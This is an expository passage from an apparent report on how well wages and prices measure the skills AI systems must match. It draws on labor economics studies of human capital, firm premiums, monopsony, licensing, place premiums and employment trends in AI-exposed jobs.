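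Deming considers one third a lower bound on the share of variation in earnings that human capital explains, partly because years of school don't measure the quality of the school. Studies that follow people between employers attribute about 40% of the variation in West Germany, and 50% in the United States, to the person rather than the firm. Deming treats this portion as human capital, though it includes anything people take from job to job, such as a talent for negotiating or an accent that employers dislike. Mincer estimated that human capital would also explain about half if one could observe how much each man had gone on learning after school.

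Economists dispute what the equation means. *Fifty Years of Mincer Earnings Regressions* (Heckman, Lochner and Todd) finds that American data from after 1950 don't fit the theory behind it, which makes *β* a doubtful measure of the return on investing in a year of school. Others argue that school mostly certifies ability that students already had. Deming thinks this effect is small, and cites a Norwegian study in which real gains in skill accounted for 70% of the private return to secondary school. These disputes matter less for a wage threshold than for education policy, because better-paid people are, on average, more able whether school builds ability or certifies it.

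### Pay and tested skill

Years of school are a rough measure of ability, so the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests people directly. In data from the survey's first round, the economist Eric Hanushek and co-authors found that workers who scored one standard deviation higher in numeracy earned 18% more on average. The difference ranged from 12% in Finland to 28% in the United States, according to a summary of their findings by Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz in an OECD chapter on how labor markets reward skills.

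That estimate did not account for schooling. For the 2022–23 round, Lassébie and colleagues compared people with equal schooling and similar backgrounds and found an average wage gain of 11%. This figure is lower mostly because the comparison is stricter. When both rounds are compared in the same way, the link between numeracy and wages barely changes.

One standard deviation is 58 points on the test, well above the 36-point gap between people with jobs and people outside the labor force. So an 11% wage gain is modest for such a large difference in skill. The gain ranges from 5% in South Korea and the Slovak Republic to 23% in Estonia. Workers two standard deviations apart would differ in pay by about 10% in Korea and about 50% in Estonia. Lassébie and colleagues note that the gains are generally larger in countries with more unequal pay, perhaps because firms there have more freedom to set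 wages. A wage gap between two workers can therefore reflect a country's pay-setting customs as much as their difference in skill.

The estimates also depend on the analyst's choices. The OECD's earlier analysis of the same round gives an average of 9% and puts Canada, Chile, England, France, Germany and Singapore at the top instead of Estonia.

Employers have come to value some skills other than numeracy more than they used to. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming, 2015) compares Americans who started work in the mid-1980s with those who started in the mid-2000s, both at ages 25 to 33. Social skills predicted wages and full-time employment significantly better in the later group. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that demand a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American labor force, while jobs that are heavy in mathematics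 but less social shrank by 3.3 points. Meanwhile, a study that Lassébie and colleagues cite finds that the effect of cognitive skill on American wages was 30% to 50% larger in the 1980s than in the 2000s.

Deming explains the value of social skill with a model in which colleagues trade tasks so that each can do what they are best at. In this model, social skill is valuable because work is divided among people, and socially skilled people lose less time and effort when they trade. An AI system that carried out a whole project by itself might need very little social skill, and the wage premium for that skill would then be a poor guide to the capabilities the system needed.

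A wage-value index also depends on its base year, because the rewards for different skills shift over decades. Using 2022 wages prevents AI from pushing down the weights, but 1985 wages would have given more weight to cognitive skill and less to social skill. Neither year's wages measure a machine's capability better than the other's.

### When an employer can count the output

All of these studies compare pay with signs of skill. Safelite, an American company that replaces car windshields, also recorded how many each worker installed. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) used those records to study the company's switch in 1994 and 1995 from paying installers by the hour to paying them per windshield.

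Under the hourly wage, an installer had to be good enough to keep the job but gained little by being better. Lazear predicted that piece rates would raise average output, attract more able workers, and widen the gap between the fastest and slowest installers. The data matched all three predictions. Lazear's 1996 paper reports a rise in output of 20% to 36%, depending on the comparison, and the final published version reports 44% per worker. Some of the rise came from the same workers producing more, and they received about half of that gain as higher pay.

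The company's hourly wages had therefore been a poor measure of what its installers could do. Some could have fitted many more windshields, but neither their pay nor their output reflected this until the pay scheme changed. Even then, pay rose by less than output.

This also affects the price of a task. Suppose an installer's output per hour rises by 20% and hourly pay by 10%. The labor for each windshield now costs about 8% less, although fitting it takes the same skill as before. Under GDPval's method, which multiplies the hours a professional needs by the hourly wage, the same job would have a lower value after the switch.

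Safelite could pay by the piece because each job had one installer and faults were easy to spot. According to Living Economics, a teaching website, the company could trace bad work to the installer, who had to fix it at their own expense. Most salaried work is harder to measure. A manager's output shows up in what other people do, and a researcher may produce nothing for two years and then something important.

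When people work in teams, wages can fail to match skill even if performance is well recorded. American professional basketball has unusually detailed statistics, and players strongly affect how well their teammates perform. Yet Lassébie and colleagues cite a study finding that a player's pay depends largely on the player's own performance and little on how much the player improves that of teammates. A study of academic economists, by contrast, found that salaries follow the contributions of an economist's co-authors more closely than the economist's own. Salaries for team work may still reflect skill on average across a large occupation, but they are weak evidence of what any one team member can do.

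### Abilities that nearly everyone has

A wage rises when few people are able and willing to do a job that employers want done. It doesn't depend on how hard the job would be for a machine.

A hotel cleaner recognizes thousands of kinds of object, handles soft and slippery things without breaking them, and can tell a guest's notes from trash. Engineers have found these abilities extremely hard to reproduce, but nearly every adult has them, so a hotel can fill the job by offering slightly more than the shop next door. Accurate arithmetic, by contrast, was scarce in people, and in the early twentieth century some earned a living as "computers", calculating all day. That ability turned out to be one of the easiest to build into a machine.

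Deming mentions two names for this mismatch. One is Moravec's paradox, that tasks people find effortless are hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that human movement and perception evolved over millions of years, whereas people have practiced abstract reasoning for only a few thousand, so reasoning still feels difficult. The other is Polanyi's paradox, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. For example, people can't write down all the rules they use to recognize a face, so they couldn't program a computer with them.

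Training on examples has weakened the second obstacle, since a model can learn rules that no one has written down. Deming wrote in 2015 that computers were still very poor at tasks that depend on such rules, including reading and reacting to other people. Advances in machine learning have since produced chatbots that hold fluent conversations, and no one could have predicted this from the wages of salespeople or nurses in 2015.

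Survey data show that common abilities are poorly paid. Lassébie and colleagues report that workers who use physical skills and dexterity more at work earn less than others with the same qualifications, test scores and occupation. Ranking tasks by pay would put much of the work done in robotics near the bottom. At Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, an AI agent worked as the manager while people made the coffee.

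Wages also depend on how willing people are to do the work. Employers can pay less for work that many people enjoy, and have to pay more for work that is dirty or dangerous. A night shift pays more than the same shift by day, but working at night is no harder for a machine.

### People choose their jobs

Wages also give a distorted picture of skill because people don't end up in jobs at random. The usual way to analyze this is the Roy model, which the economist A. D. Roy set out in 1951. Each person has one level of potential earnings in each job and takes the job that pays them more. The average wage in job 1 is therefore

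E[*w*₁ | *w*₁ > *w*₂],

the average for the people who do better in job 1 than in job 2. It can differ greatly from what an average person would earn there.

In this invented example, anyone can be a competent clerk, but talent for design varies:

| | As a clerk | As a designer | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $50,000 | $90,000 | Design |
| Ben | $50,000 | $60,000 | Design |
| Carla | $50,000 | $30,000 | Clerking |
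| Dev | $50,000 | $10,000 | Clerking |
| Average of all four | $50,000 | $47,500 | |
| Average of those who choose the job | $50,000 | $75,000 | |

In the wage statistics, designers earn 50% more than clerks. But if all four people worked in design, their average pay would be slightly lower than if they all worked as clerks. The statistics cover only people in jobs they are good at, so they leave out what Dev, who is very bad at design, would earn as a designer.

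Choice of job also complicates the numeracy results. When Lassébie and colleagues compared people within the same occupation and in similar jobs and firms, the wage gain from one standard deviation of numeracy fell from 11% to 7%. Much of the reward for numeracy therefore seems to come from getting into a better-paid occupation. It is hard to say which figure is right, because the 11% includes whatever else makes those occupations pay well, while the 7% leaves out the benefit of getting into them. Selection probably distorts the 7% too. If an accounting firm hires someone weak in numeracy, that person probably has some other strength, such as a gift for calming clients, which makes numeracy seem to matter less within the firm than it does.

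The same person can also earn different wages in different jobs. Deming found that workers earned more after moving into an occupation that demands more social skill, and that the gain was larger for people with better social skills. The OECD finds that overqualified workers earn 12% less. About a third of workers in its member countries are in jobs that don't match their qualifications, skills or field of study.

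These mismatches affect what people produce as well as what they earn. *Adult Skills and Productivity* (Andrews, Égert and de La Maisonneuve, 2025) compares tested skills with the productivity of whole industries rather than with wages. Differences in skill account for about a quarter of the productivity gaps between countries, and differences in how skilled people are spread across jobs and firms account for at least another 12%.

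### Ranking people and ranking machines

The share of variation explained can be turned into odds. Suppose that skill and the logarithm of pay both follow bell curves, and that skill explains a share *R*² of the variation in pay. If one picks two workers at random, the better-paid one is also the more skilled with probability

½ + arcsin(*R*)/π.

If skill explains 35% of the variance in wages, which is Deming's figure, the higher-paid of two people is the more skilled one about 70% of the time. At the 50% found in studies that follow people between employers, this rises to 75%. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, so pay is a usable but poor guide to which of two people is more skilled.

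Average pay across many people is a more reliable guide to skill than one person's pay, because individual luck mostly cancels out. Within one country and one period, it is a reasonable way to rank the grades of a profession, such as junior accountants, senior accountants and partners, by how hard it is to find people who can do the work.

That ranking doesn't carry over to machines, because employers pay extra only for abilities on which applicants differ. A hospital pays a surgeon more than a porter, but none of the difference is for being able to see, walk, or understand a colleague's half-finished sentence, since applicants for both jobs can do all of these. A machine built to do either job needs those shared abilities too, and they may be the hardest to build.

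Human abilities also tend to occur together. A lawyer who can draft a merger agreement can almost certainly keep a calendar and notice when an order for rubber gloves is far too large. A high wage is therefore fair evidence that a person can do many things the employer never tested. A model that drafts the same agreement may fail at the calendar, so the $2,000 a client would have paid a lawyer for the draft is evidence of little beyond the model's ability to draft.

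## How far do rents, employer power and location distort wages?

A person's pay also depends on their employer, industry, country and licensing rules. These factors change the price of a task and therefore the wage value credited to an AI system for completing it. If a task's price is above the worker's marginal product, the AI will cross a threshold fixed in dollars at a lower level of ability than intended, or at a higher level if the price is below the marginal product.

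### The same worker at a different firm

Economists separate the worker's part of pay from the firm's by following people who change jobs. Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis (1999), in *High Wage Workers and High Wage Firms*, introduced the standard method, using data on more than a million French workers and over 500,000 employers. It splits the pay *w* of worker *i* at firm *j* in year *t* as follows:

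ln *w*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *ψ*ⱼ + *βX*ᵢₜ + *u*ᵢₜ.

Here *α* is the part of pay the worker would carry to any job, and *ψ* is the premium or discount the firm applies to everyone it employs. *X* covers things like experience, and *u* is luck. If an accountant moves from a bank to a retailer and takes a 10% pay cut, *α* hasn't changed, so the cut measures the difference between the two firms. Chains of such moves make it possible to compare firms that never exchange staff directly. The method can't estimate *ψ* for a firm that nobody joins or leaves.

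Researchers then calculate how much of the variation in pay comes from differences in *ψ*. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) reviews the results and explains why the early ones were too high. Many firms in the data have only a few workers who moved to or from another firm. If one of three such workers got a lucky raise, the firm seems to pay better than it does, and errors like this make firms seem more different than they are. Correcting for these errors reduces the share of pay variation attributed to firms. *Generalized AKM* (Del Prato, Korobka and Zacchia, 2026) finds that this share falls further in Portugal after accounting for more characteristics of workers and firms. The most recent American figure below comes from the *Online Appendix for Rising Top, Falling Bottom*.

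| Data | Firms' share of the variation in (log) pay |
|---|---|
| Earlier studies (middle half of estimates) | 15% to 25% |
| Five countries, before correction | 12% to 24% |
| The same five countries, after correction | 5% to 17% |
| Portugal, after correction | 14.4%, or 12.1% with more controls |
| United States, 2012–2018 | 7.9% |

Firms' 7.9% share of the variance still amounts to a large difference in pay, because variance is built from squared differences. Total variance in the American data is 0.915, so the firm part is 0.072 and its standard deviation is 0.27. A worker who moves from an average firm to one that pays one standard deviation more earns about 31% more. These are annual earnings, so some of the difference may reflect longer hours.

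The method assumes that a firm gives everyone the same percentage premium, which isn't quite true. Bonhomme and colleagues cite studies in which men and women, or different racial groups, gain different amounts from the same firms. The method also can't be used to tell why a firm pays more. The premium may be a rent, if the firm shares its profits with its staff, or it may make up for bad working conditions.

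Some premiums are common to a whole industry. In France, Abowd and colleagues attributed about 90% of the pay gaps between industries to the people who work in them, which would leave little for the industry itself. More recent American work finds a bigger role for industries. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2024), in *Industry Wage Differentials*, explain that simple comparisons overstate industry premiums because better-paying industries also employ more skilled people. Tracking people who switch industries understates the premiums, because those who move to a better-paying industry tend to leave one of the better-paying firms in the old industry and join one of the worse-paying firms in the new one. Card and colleagues average the premiums of all the workplaces in each industry, and find that these averages have a standard deviation of about 12% across narrowly defined industries.

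GDPval prices tasks at the average wage in an occupation, which evens out pay differences between firms. But if an occupation is found mostly in one well-paying industry, its average wage still includes that industry's premium.

### How much employers can hold wages down

A firm that cuts pay slightly loses only some of its workers, whereas in a perfectly competitive labor market it would lose all of them. Workers stay because they don't know about every other job, live too far from some, or like the job they have. This gives employers monopsony power, and the simplest model of it can be used to calculate how far below the marginal product they would set the wage.

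Suppose each worker adds *m* to revenue, the firm offers everyone a wage *w*, and *L*(*w*) people accept. Profit is

(*m* − *w*) × *L*(*w*).

A slightly higher wage attracts more workers, each of whom brings in *m* − *w*, but the firm has to pay the raise to everyone it already employs. Profit is highest where the gain equals the cost:

(*m* − *w*) × *L*′(*w*) = *L*(*w*).

Let *e* be the elasticity of labor supply to the firm, the percentage by which its workforce grows when it raises pay by 1%. In symbols, *e* = *wL*′(*w*)/*L*(*w*). Substituting this gives (*m* − *w*)/*w* = 1/*e*, and therefore

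*w* = *m* × *e*/(1 + *e*).

*Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) collects estimates of *e* from 73 studies. The last column below gives the formula's result for some of them.

| Elasticity *e* | Where it comes from | Wage as a share of marginal product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Small online tasks | 9% |
| 1.2 | A quarter of the studies find less than this | 55% |
| 1.9 | The median study | 66% |
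| 4 | Construction firms bidding for government contracts | 80% |

Direct estimates also find a gap between pay and output. In *Monopsony in the US Labor Market*, Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022) estimated that an extra worker at an American manufacturing plant added 1.53 times the wage on average, so workers got 65 cents of each extra dollar they brought in. The formula gives almost exactly the same share for the median elasticity, though the match may be partly luck. Caldwell and colleagues warn that estimates like these are sensitive to how researchers model production.

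If all wages were 65% of marginal product, AI would reach a $1 million threshold only when it could do work worth about $1.54 million to employers. The size of the error also depends on the base year. Yeh and colleagues find that the gap between pay and output in manufacturing narrowed from the late 1970s to the early 2000s and has widened sharply since.

The lowest elasticity in the table comes from the market that seems closest to AI tests that use freelance prices. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, clients post small tasks online and anyone registered can accept them. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated how workers respond to pay there, using a large set of posted tasks and five experiments that varied pay at random. In one experiment, described by Caldwell and colleagues, people who had finished a first task were offered a random rate between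 5 and 15 cents per image to label more images. Higher rates attracted only slightly more people, which gave an elasticity of about 0.1. At that elasticity, according to the formula, a client who paid 10 cents for a label would get $1.10 of value from it.

No one has measured that $1.10. Caldwell and colleagues stress that an elasticity measures how much power an employer has, and that employers may not use all of it. They may not know how workers would respond, or may pay more because they think it is fair or want careful work. Short experiments also give low elasticities, since people need time to find alternatives. In one study, the short-run elasticity was 1 to 2, which under the formula would put wages at 50% to 67% of marginal product. The long-run elasticity was 4 to 6, which would put them at 80% to 86%.

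Mechanical Turk also differs from the market behind the Remote Labor Index. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, some of its tasks take less than a minute, and pay can be as low as one cent, whereas projects in the index typically take hours. Freelancers on large platforms also name their own price. Brinatti, Cravino and colleagues (2023) found in *The International Price of Remote Work* that clients on one such platform paid on average only 2% less than the rate on the freelancer's profile. A model in which the client sets the wage fits this market poorly, so the 9% figure is probably a poor guide to the prices in the index. Clients could still have some power, because freelancers who need work may ask for less than their work is worth.

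Employers may also have more power over some workers than over others doing the same job. A study of Brazilian textile firms found elasticities of 1.2 for women and 2.7 for men. By the formula, women would be paid 55% of their marginal product and men 73%. A test that priced each task at the wage of the person doing it would therefore give the AI about a third more credit for matching a man than for matching an equally productive woman.

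### Licenses, unions, dangerous jobs and stars

Occupational licensing and unions push wages up. Licensing limits competition by requiring people to pass an exam or finish a course before they can enter a trade. Estimates of the resulting pay gain in the United States range from about 5% to 18%, partly because licensed workers differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. Union members typically earn 10% to 20% more than comparable non-members. Both premiums would make an AI reach a wage-based threshold early, because the wage of the worker it matched would include pay for the license or union contract as well as for the work.

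Unions can also partly offset employer power. If a worker earns 65% of marginal product and a union wins a 15% raise, the wage rises to about 75% of marginal product. A wage that includes a union premium may therefore be closer to the value of the work than one that doesn't. An evaluator who corrected for unions but not for employer power would make the figure less accurate.

Extra pay for dangerous work also causes a threshold to be reached early. American safety regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, a figure they base largely on how much more people earn in riskier jobs. At $10 million, a job with an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death each year would pay about $1,000 more a year. If a robot took over the job, that $1,000 would count toward its measured capability too. For office work, the extra pay is usually close to zero.

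Pleasant jobs often don't pay less, though the same logic implies they should. In *Home Sweet Home*, Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) found that workers valued remote work three to five times as much as earlier studies had suggested, yet remote technology jobs in their salary data paid no less than identical office jobs. Caldwell and colleagues similarly report that better-paying firms tend to offer conditions as good as or better than those at other firms. An evaluator therefore can't remove this error by looking up what workers say a benefit is worth and adding it to the wage.

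Superstar pay is the largest of these distortions, though it affects few people. When one person's work can reach a huge market or guide a huge company, a tiny advantage in talent is worth a lot of money. The economists Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier estimated in 2008 that replacing the 250th best American chief executive with the best would raise the company's value by only 0.016%, yet the best earned more than six times as much. A test that valued each executive's decisions according to their pay would therefore give an AI more than six times as much credit for matching the best executive as for matching the 250th, though the two have almost the same ability.

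### The same worker in a different country

Most of the differences so far are well under a factor of two, but crossing a border can change a person's pay by much more. This effect is hard to measure because people who emigrate may be unusually able compared with those who stay.

A visa lottery solved that problem for one group of programmers. In 2007 and 2008, the United States received more applications for skilled-worker visas than it could grant, so it chose which to process by lottery. *The Roots of Global Wage Gaps* (Clemens 2010) uses the personnel records of an Indian software company that had entered 14,799 of its employees. Winners and losers were alike on average, worked for the same firm, and were usually on the same project team. Working outside India raised a person's annual earnings by $55,000 to $58,000, to about six times what they would have been in India. Adjusted for the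 higher cost of living abroad, their pay was still 2 to 2.5 times as high.

If the programmers earned more abroad because they had learned more there, they should have kept some of the gain after returning home. They kept very little. Clemens estimates, from the pay of lottery winners who were back in India, that experience abroad raised earnings in India by at most 6.3%.

The comparison is imperfect, partly because nearly 14% of the applicants had left the company before Clemens could observe their pay. Team members abroad also did more of the high-level design, while those in India wrote more of the code, so some of the raise may be for different work. But those abroad had the same training and ability, and it is hard to see how a change of duties alone could raise pay sixfold.

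Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett (2016), in *Bounding the Price Equivalent of Migration Barriers*, compared male immigrants in the United States with similar men in 42 home countries. The men were aged 35 to 39 and had 9 to 12 years of schooling from their home country. The researchers adjusted for the possibility that emigrants are more able than people who stay. A man from the median country would earn at least 3.95 times as much in the United States, after adjusting for prices. This lower bound ranged from 1.7 times for Morocco to 16.4 times for Yemen.

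This "place premium" need not be a rent. Clemens argues that the programmers produced more for clients when they worked on site, since clients were willing to pay even more than the wage difference to have them there. Both wages may then be close to the marginal product in each place. This is a deeper problem for a capability threshold than monopsony is, because even a perfect measure of marginal product would give the same person two very different values.

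Remote work narrows the wage gap between countries but doesn't close it. Brinatti and colleagues collected the profiles of about 100,000 freelancers on a global platform in 2019 and 2020. Indian freelancers earned on average a third as much as American ones, though both could apply for the same jobs. The freelancer's country accounted for 31% of the variation in pay, more than all the other characteristics combined, including test scores, experience and occupation, while the client's country accounted for almost none. Freelancers in richer countries earned more even when they worked for the same client, probably because they could also earn more in a local job.

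### One project, three prices

Suppose an American freelancer charges $36 an hour for a programming project that takes 25 hours (both figures are invented). An Indian freelancer on the same platform might charge a third of that rate, as in the data from Brinatti and colleagues, and a programmer employed in India might earn a sixth of it, as in the visa lottery. Now suppose a test contains 100 such projects, and a law sets its threshold at $15,000 of accepted work.

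| Whose pay sets the price | Price per project | Projects the AI must complete to reach $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| American freelancer | $900 | 17 |
| Indian freelancer on the same platform | $300 | 50 |
| Programmer employed in India | $150 | 100 |

Depending on which of the three prices is used, the same law would take effect when AI could do a sixth, half or all of the same projects. An agent that succeeded on 15.8% of them, as Claude Fable 5 did on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026, would be below the threshold at all three prices. An agent that succeeded on 41.3%, as Fable 5.2 did in November, would be above the threshold at American prices but below it at Indian prices.

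Adjusting for the cost of living would narrow the pay gap between the American and Indian employees, but a gap of 2 to 2.5 times would remain. Exchange rates also affect dollar wages. Brinatti and colleagues estimate that when a country's currency falls by 10% against the dollar, its freelancers' dollar rates fall by about 2%. An AI's work, valued at those rates, would then be worth slightly less even though the AI hadn't changed.

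Setting the threshold as a share of the total price avoids the problem if all the prices come from one place. An agent that completes half the projects scores 50% whether they cost $900 each or $150 each. This doesn't work if the prices come from different countries. Suppose Americans sold 50 projects for $900 each and Indians sold another 50 for $300 each. An agent that could do only the American projects would score 75%, and one that could do only the Indian ones would score 25%. A benchmark that keeps each freelancer's original price, as the Remote Labor Index does, is open to this error.

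### Which errors average out

A large test averages out pricing errors that are unrelated to what AI can do. If firms' premiums have a standard deviation of 27%, the price of a single project may be far off, but the error in the average price of 240 projects from 240 firms is about 27%/√240, or 1.7%. Tasks from the same industry also share an industry premium, and the error from those premiums shrinks only as the test covers more industries. With 20 industries and a standard deviation of 12%, that error would be about 2.7%.

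Averaging doesn't help if AI is better at the tasks that are overpriced. Let *V* be the share of the work that AI can do, valued without distortion, and suppose the tasks it can do are overpriced by a factor *k* relative to the rest. The measured share is then

*V*′ = *kV* / (*kV* + 1 − *V*).

If AI can do 40% of the work, a 15% licensing premium on those tasks raises the measured share only to 43%. If the tasks AI can do are priced at American rates and the rest at Indian rates, *k* is 3 and the measured share is 67%. If the prices are reversed, it is 18%. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make these estimates more precise without correcting the error.

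A fixed price list can remove some of the errors that averaging leaves. It has one price for each kind of task, taken from one country and one base year, no matter who originally did the work.

| Distortion | Effect on a fixed dollar threshold | Does averaging over many tasks remove it? | Does a fixed price list remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm premiums | Early at generous firms, late at others | Mostly, if the tasks come from many firms | Yes, if each price is an average over firms |
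| Industry premiums | Early in well-paying industries, late in others | Only with many industries | No, unless similar tasks in all industries share a price |
| Employer power | Late | No, because most employers have some | No, but it stops changes over time |
| Licensing and unions | Early, or less late where employers have power | No | No, but it stops changes over time |
| Extra pay for danger | Early, mainly for physical work | Only if few tasks are dangerous | No |
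| Superstar pay | Early once AI can do the star's task | No, because one fee can dominate the total | Only if the list caps the highest prices |
| Location | Early at rich-country prices, late at poor-country prices | No | Yes, for differences between tasks |

A price list would help most with location, which is also the largest distortion for most work, but someone still has to choose which country's prices to use. If the list were based on what employees earn in India, the $15,000 threshold would have to be lowered to $2,500 to be reached at the same level of ability as with the American freelancer's prices. The dollar threshold therefore has to be stated together with the price list that the regulator used to set it.

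## Do wage and employment statistics register what AI can do?

The tests in the previous sections require people to choose tasks, judge the results and agree on prices, but governments and payroll companies already collect employment and pay statistics for other reasons. If AI can do a certain kind of work, employers should eventually hire fewer people for it or change what they pay, and a law could require stronger safeguards once the change reached a certain size. Such a threshold could be crossed only after firms had acted on what AI can do, so its usefulness depends on how soon and how clearly the statistics change.

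### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest change so far is among young Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each job's tasks are to language models, and compared employment by age.

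Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were now 89, and there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers has little effect on the totals because they make up less than a tenth of the sample. Employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

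Firms opened the gap by hiring fewer young people, and did not dismiss more of them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude, and not in those where they mostly work alongside it. Base pay hardly moved, so a threshold set on salaries would have missed the change almost entirely. (The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.)

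Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed jobs employ more graduates, who may have had other troubles, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Adjusting for the share of graduates reduces the gap to 9 points. This adjustment is debatable, because AI may be replacing the knowledge that colleges teach.

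Exposed jobs had also boomed during the pandemic. They gained 13 points on the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, then lost 30. About 13 of those 30 points reversed the boom, but the decline continued for more than three years afterward, which a return to normal can't explain.

A bigger worry is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The ADP clients in the sample tend to be larger firms with more exposed jobs.

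Stanford and ADP now publish updated figures every month. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* treats the groups most susceptible to AI as a leading indicator for the wider labor market. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which covers 25,000 firms up to April 2026, reports that young workers' employment has fallen by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations since ChatGPT appeared and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Employment among workers of all ages has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

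Several studies that the lab reviews find little or no effect:

- The Budget Lab at Yale used the government's monthly household survey and found little relationship between exposure and total employment. This doesn't contradict the ADP results, which show no economy-wide losses either, and the survey's samples are too small to follow young people in particular occupations.
- Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, one would expect a difference.
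- Lambert and Schindler found that junior hiring fell in exposed jobs, but that remote work could explain it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after accounting for remote work, perhaps because they use payrolls and the other study used online profiles and job postings.
- Johnston and Makridis, with American data up to 2024, found that exposure went along with *rising* employment in a sector.

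Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used American résumés and job postings and found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to firms that didn't. AI probably explains some of the gap among young workers, but nobody can yet say how much.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would be slow to reflect what AI can do. It widened from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold over roughly the same period. The exposure ratings also stay fixed, so an occupation doesn't join the exposed group when newer models can do its tasks.

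### Job cuts, productivity and labor's share

Employers sometimes name AI as the reason for a layoff. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives 75,321 cuts for November 2026 and 692,510 for the first eleven months, down 41% from a year earlier. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that employers attributed 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28%, to AI. The AI-attributed total since January was 142,393, up 160% from a year earlier but still fewer than one for every thousand American workers.

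The November figure was more than 16 times October's, but AI did not become 16 times more capable in a month. A few large employers can cause a jump like this. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Such announcements reflect what managers expect AI to do years from now as well as what it can do today.

Employers also choose which reason to give for job cuts. A company with falling sales may prefer to cite automation, while one that stops hiring graduates announces nothing. The payroll data suggest that cutting back on graduate hiring is the more common response. In October the trade publication Human Resources Director already doubted, in *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), that labor data supported the employers' explanations. The Center for AI Safety converts the announced cuts into lost wages, but acknowledges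 in *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) that this leaves out new jobs, productivity gains and people who find other work.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, should rise if AI helps people do more. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the first estimate for that quarter, an annual rate of 3.6%. Over the year to that quarter, growth was a more ordinary 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Output per hour also rises when firms buy better machinery or the least productive businesses close.

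A real contribution from AI could easily be too small to detect in these numbers. Suppose AI makes people 25% more productive at tasks that account for 4% of the economy. Total output per hour would rise by about 1%. If that took two years, AI would add half a percentage point a year, only a third of the difference between the two figures above. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites productivity gains of 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development, but calls the evidence for the whole economy early and mixed.

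If machines take over work from people, labor's share of income should fall and capital's share should rise. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that capital's share has kept growing. But it was already rising long before ChatGPT, and higher profit margins or weaker bargaining power for workers would also raise it.

The lab tracks capital's share as one of 12 signs of explosive, AI-driven growth. In May 2026 it rated capital's share and one other sign as strong evidence, three as mild evidence and seven as no evidence. One of the seven was total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and capital don't account for.

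### Why automation raises some wages and lowers others

Better data on pay would not solve the problem, because automation can raise or lower wages. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) explains why by treating an occupation as a bundle of tasks, all of which each worker must be able to do. Some of the tasks need training, and nearly anyone could do the others. When a machine takes over some tasks, the remaining ones determine who is qualified for the job.

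If automation removes the simple tasks from an occupation, workers spend their time on the expert ones, so fewer people qualify and they are better paid. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so they enter the occupation and pay falls.

Computers changed the work of two kinds of clerk in opposite ways. Accounting clerks used to record transactions and reconcile bank statements. Software took over much of that and left them with problems that call for judgment and specialized knowledge. Inventory clerks used to compute prices and check stock against specifications. Once computers did this, the clerks mostly counted, weighed and shelved goods.

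| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million (−32%) | $13.07 | $18.17 (+39%) |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million (+175%) | $14.30 | $12.43 (−13%) |

(Pay is adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give the percentages.)

A pattern in two occupations could be a coincidence, so Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find the tasks each occupation had lost or gained, and rated a task as more expert if its description used rare words that belong to a particular field. Occupations that lost expert tasks tended to see pay fall and employment grow, while those that lost simple tasks tended to see the reverse. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason for the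 decline in accounting clerks, which is that firms needed fewer of them once each clerk could do much more.

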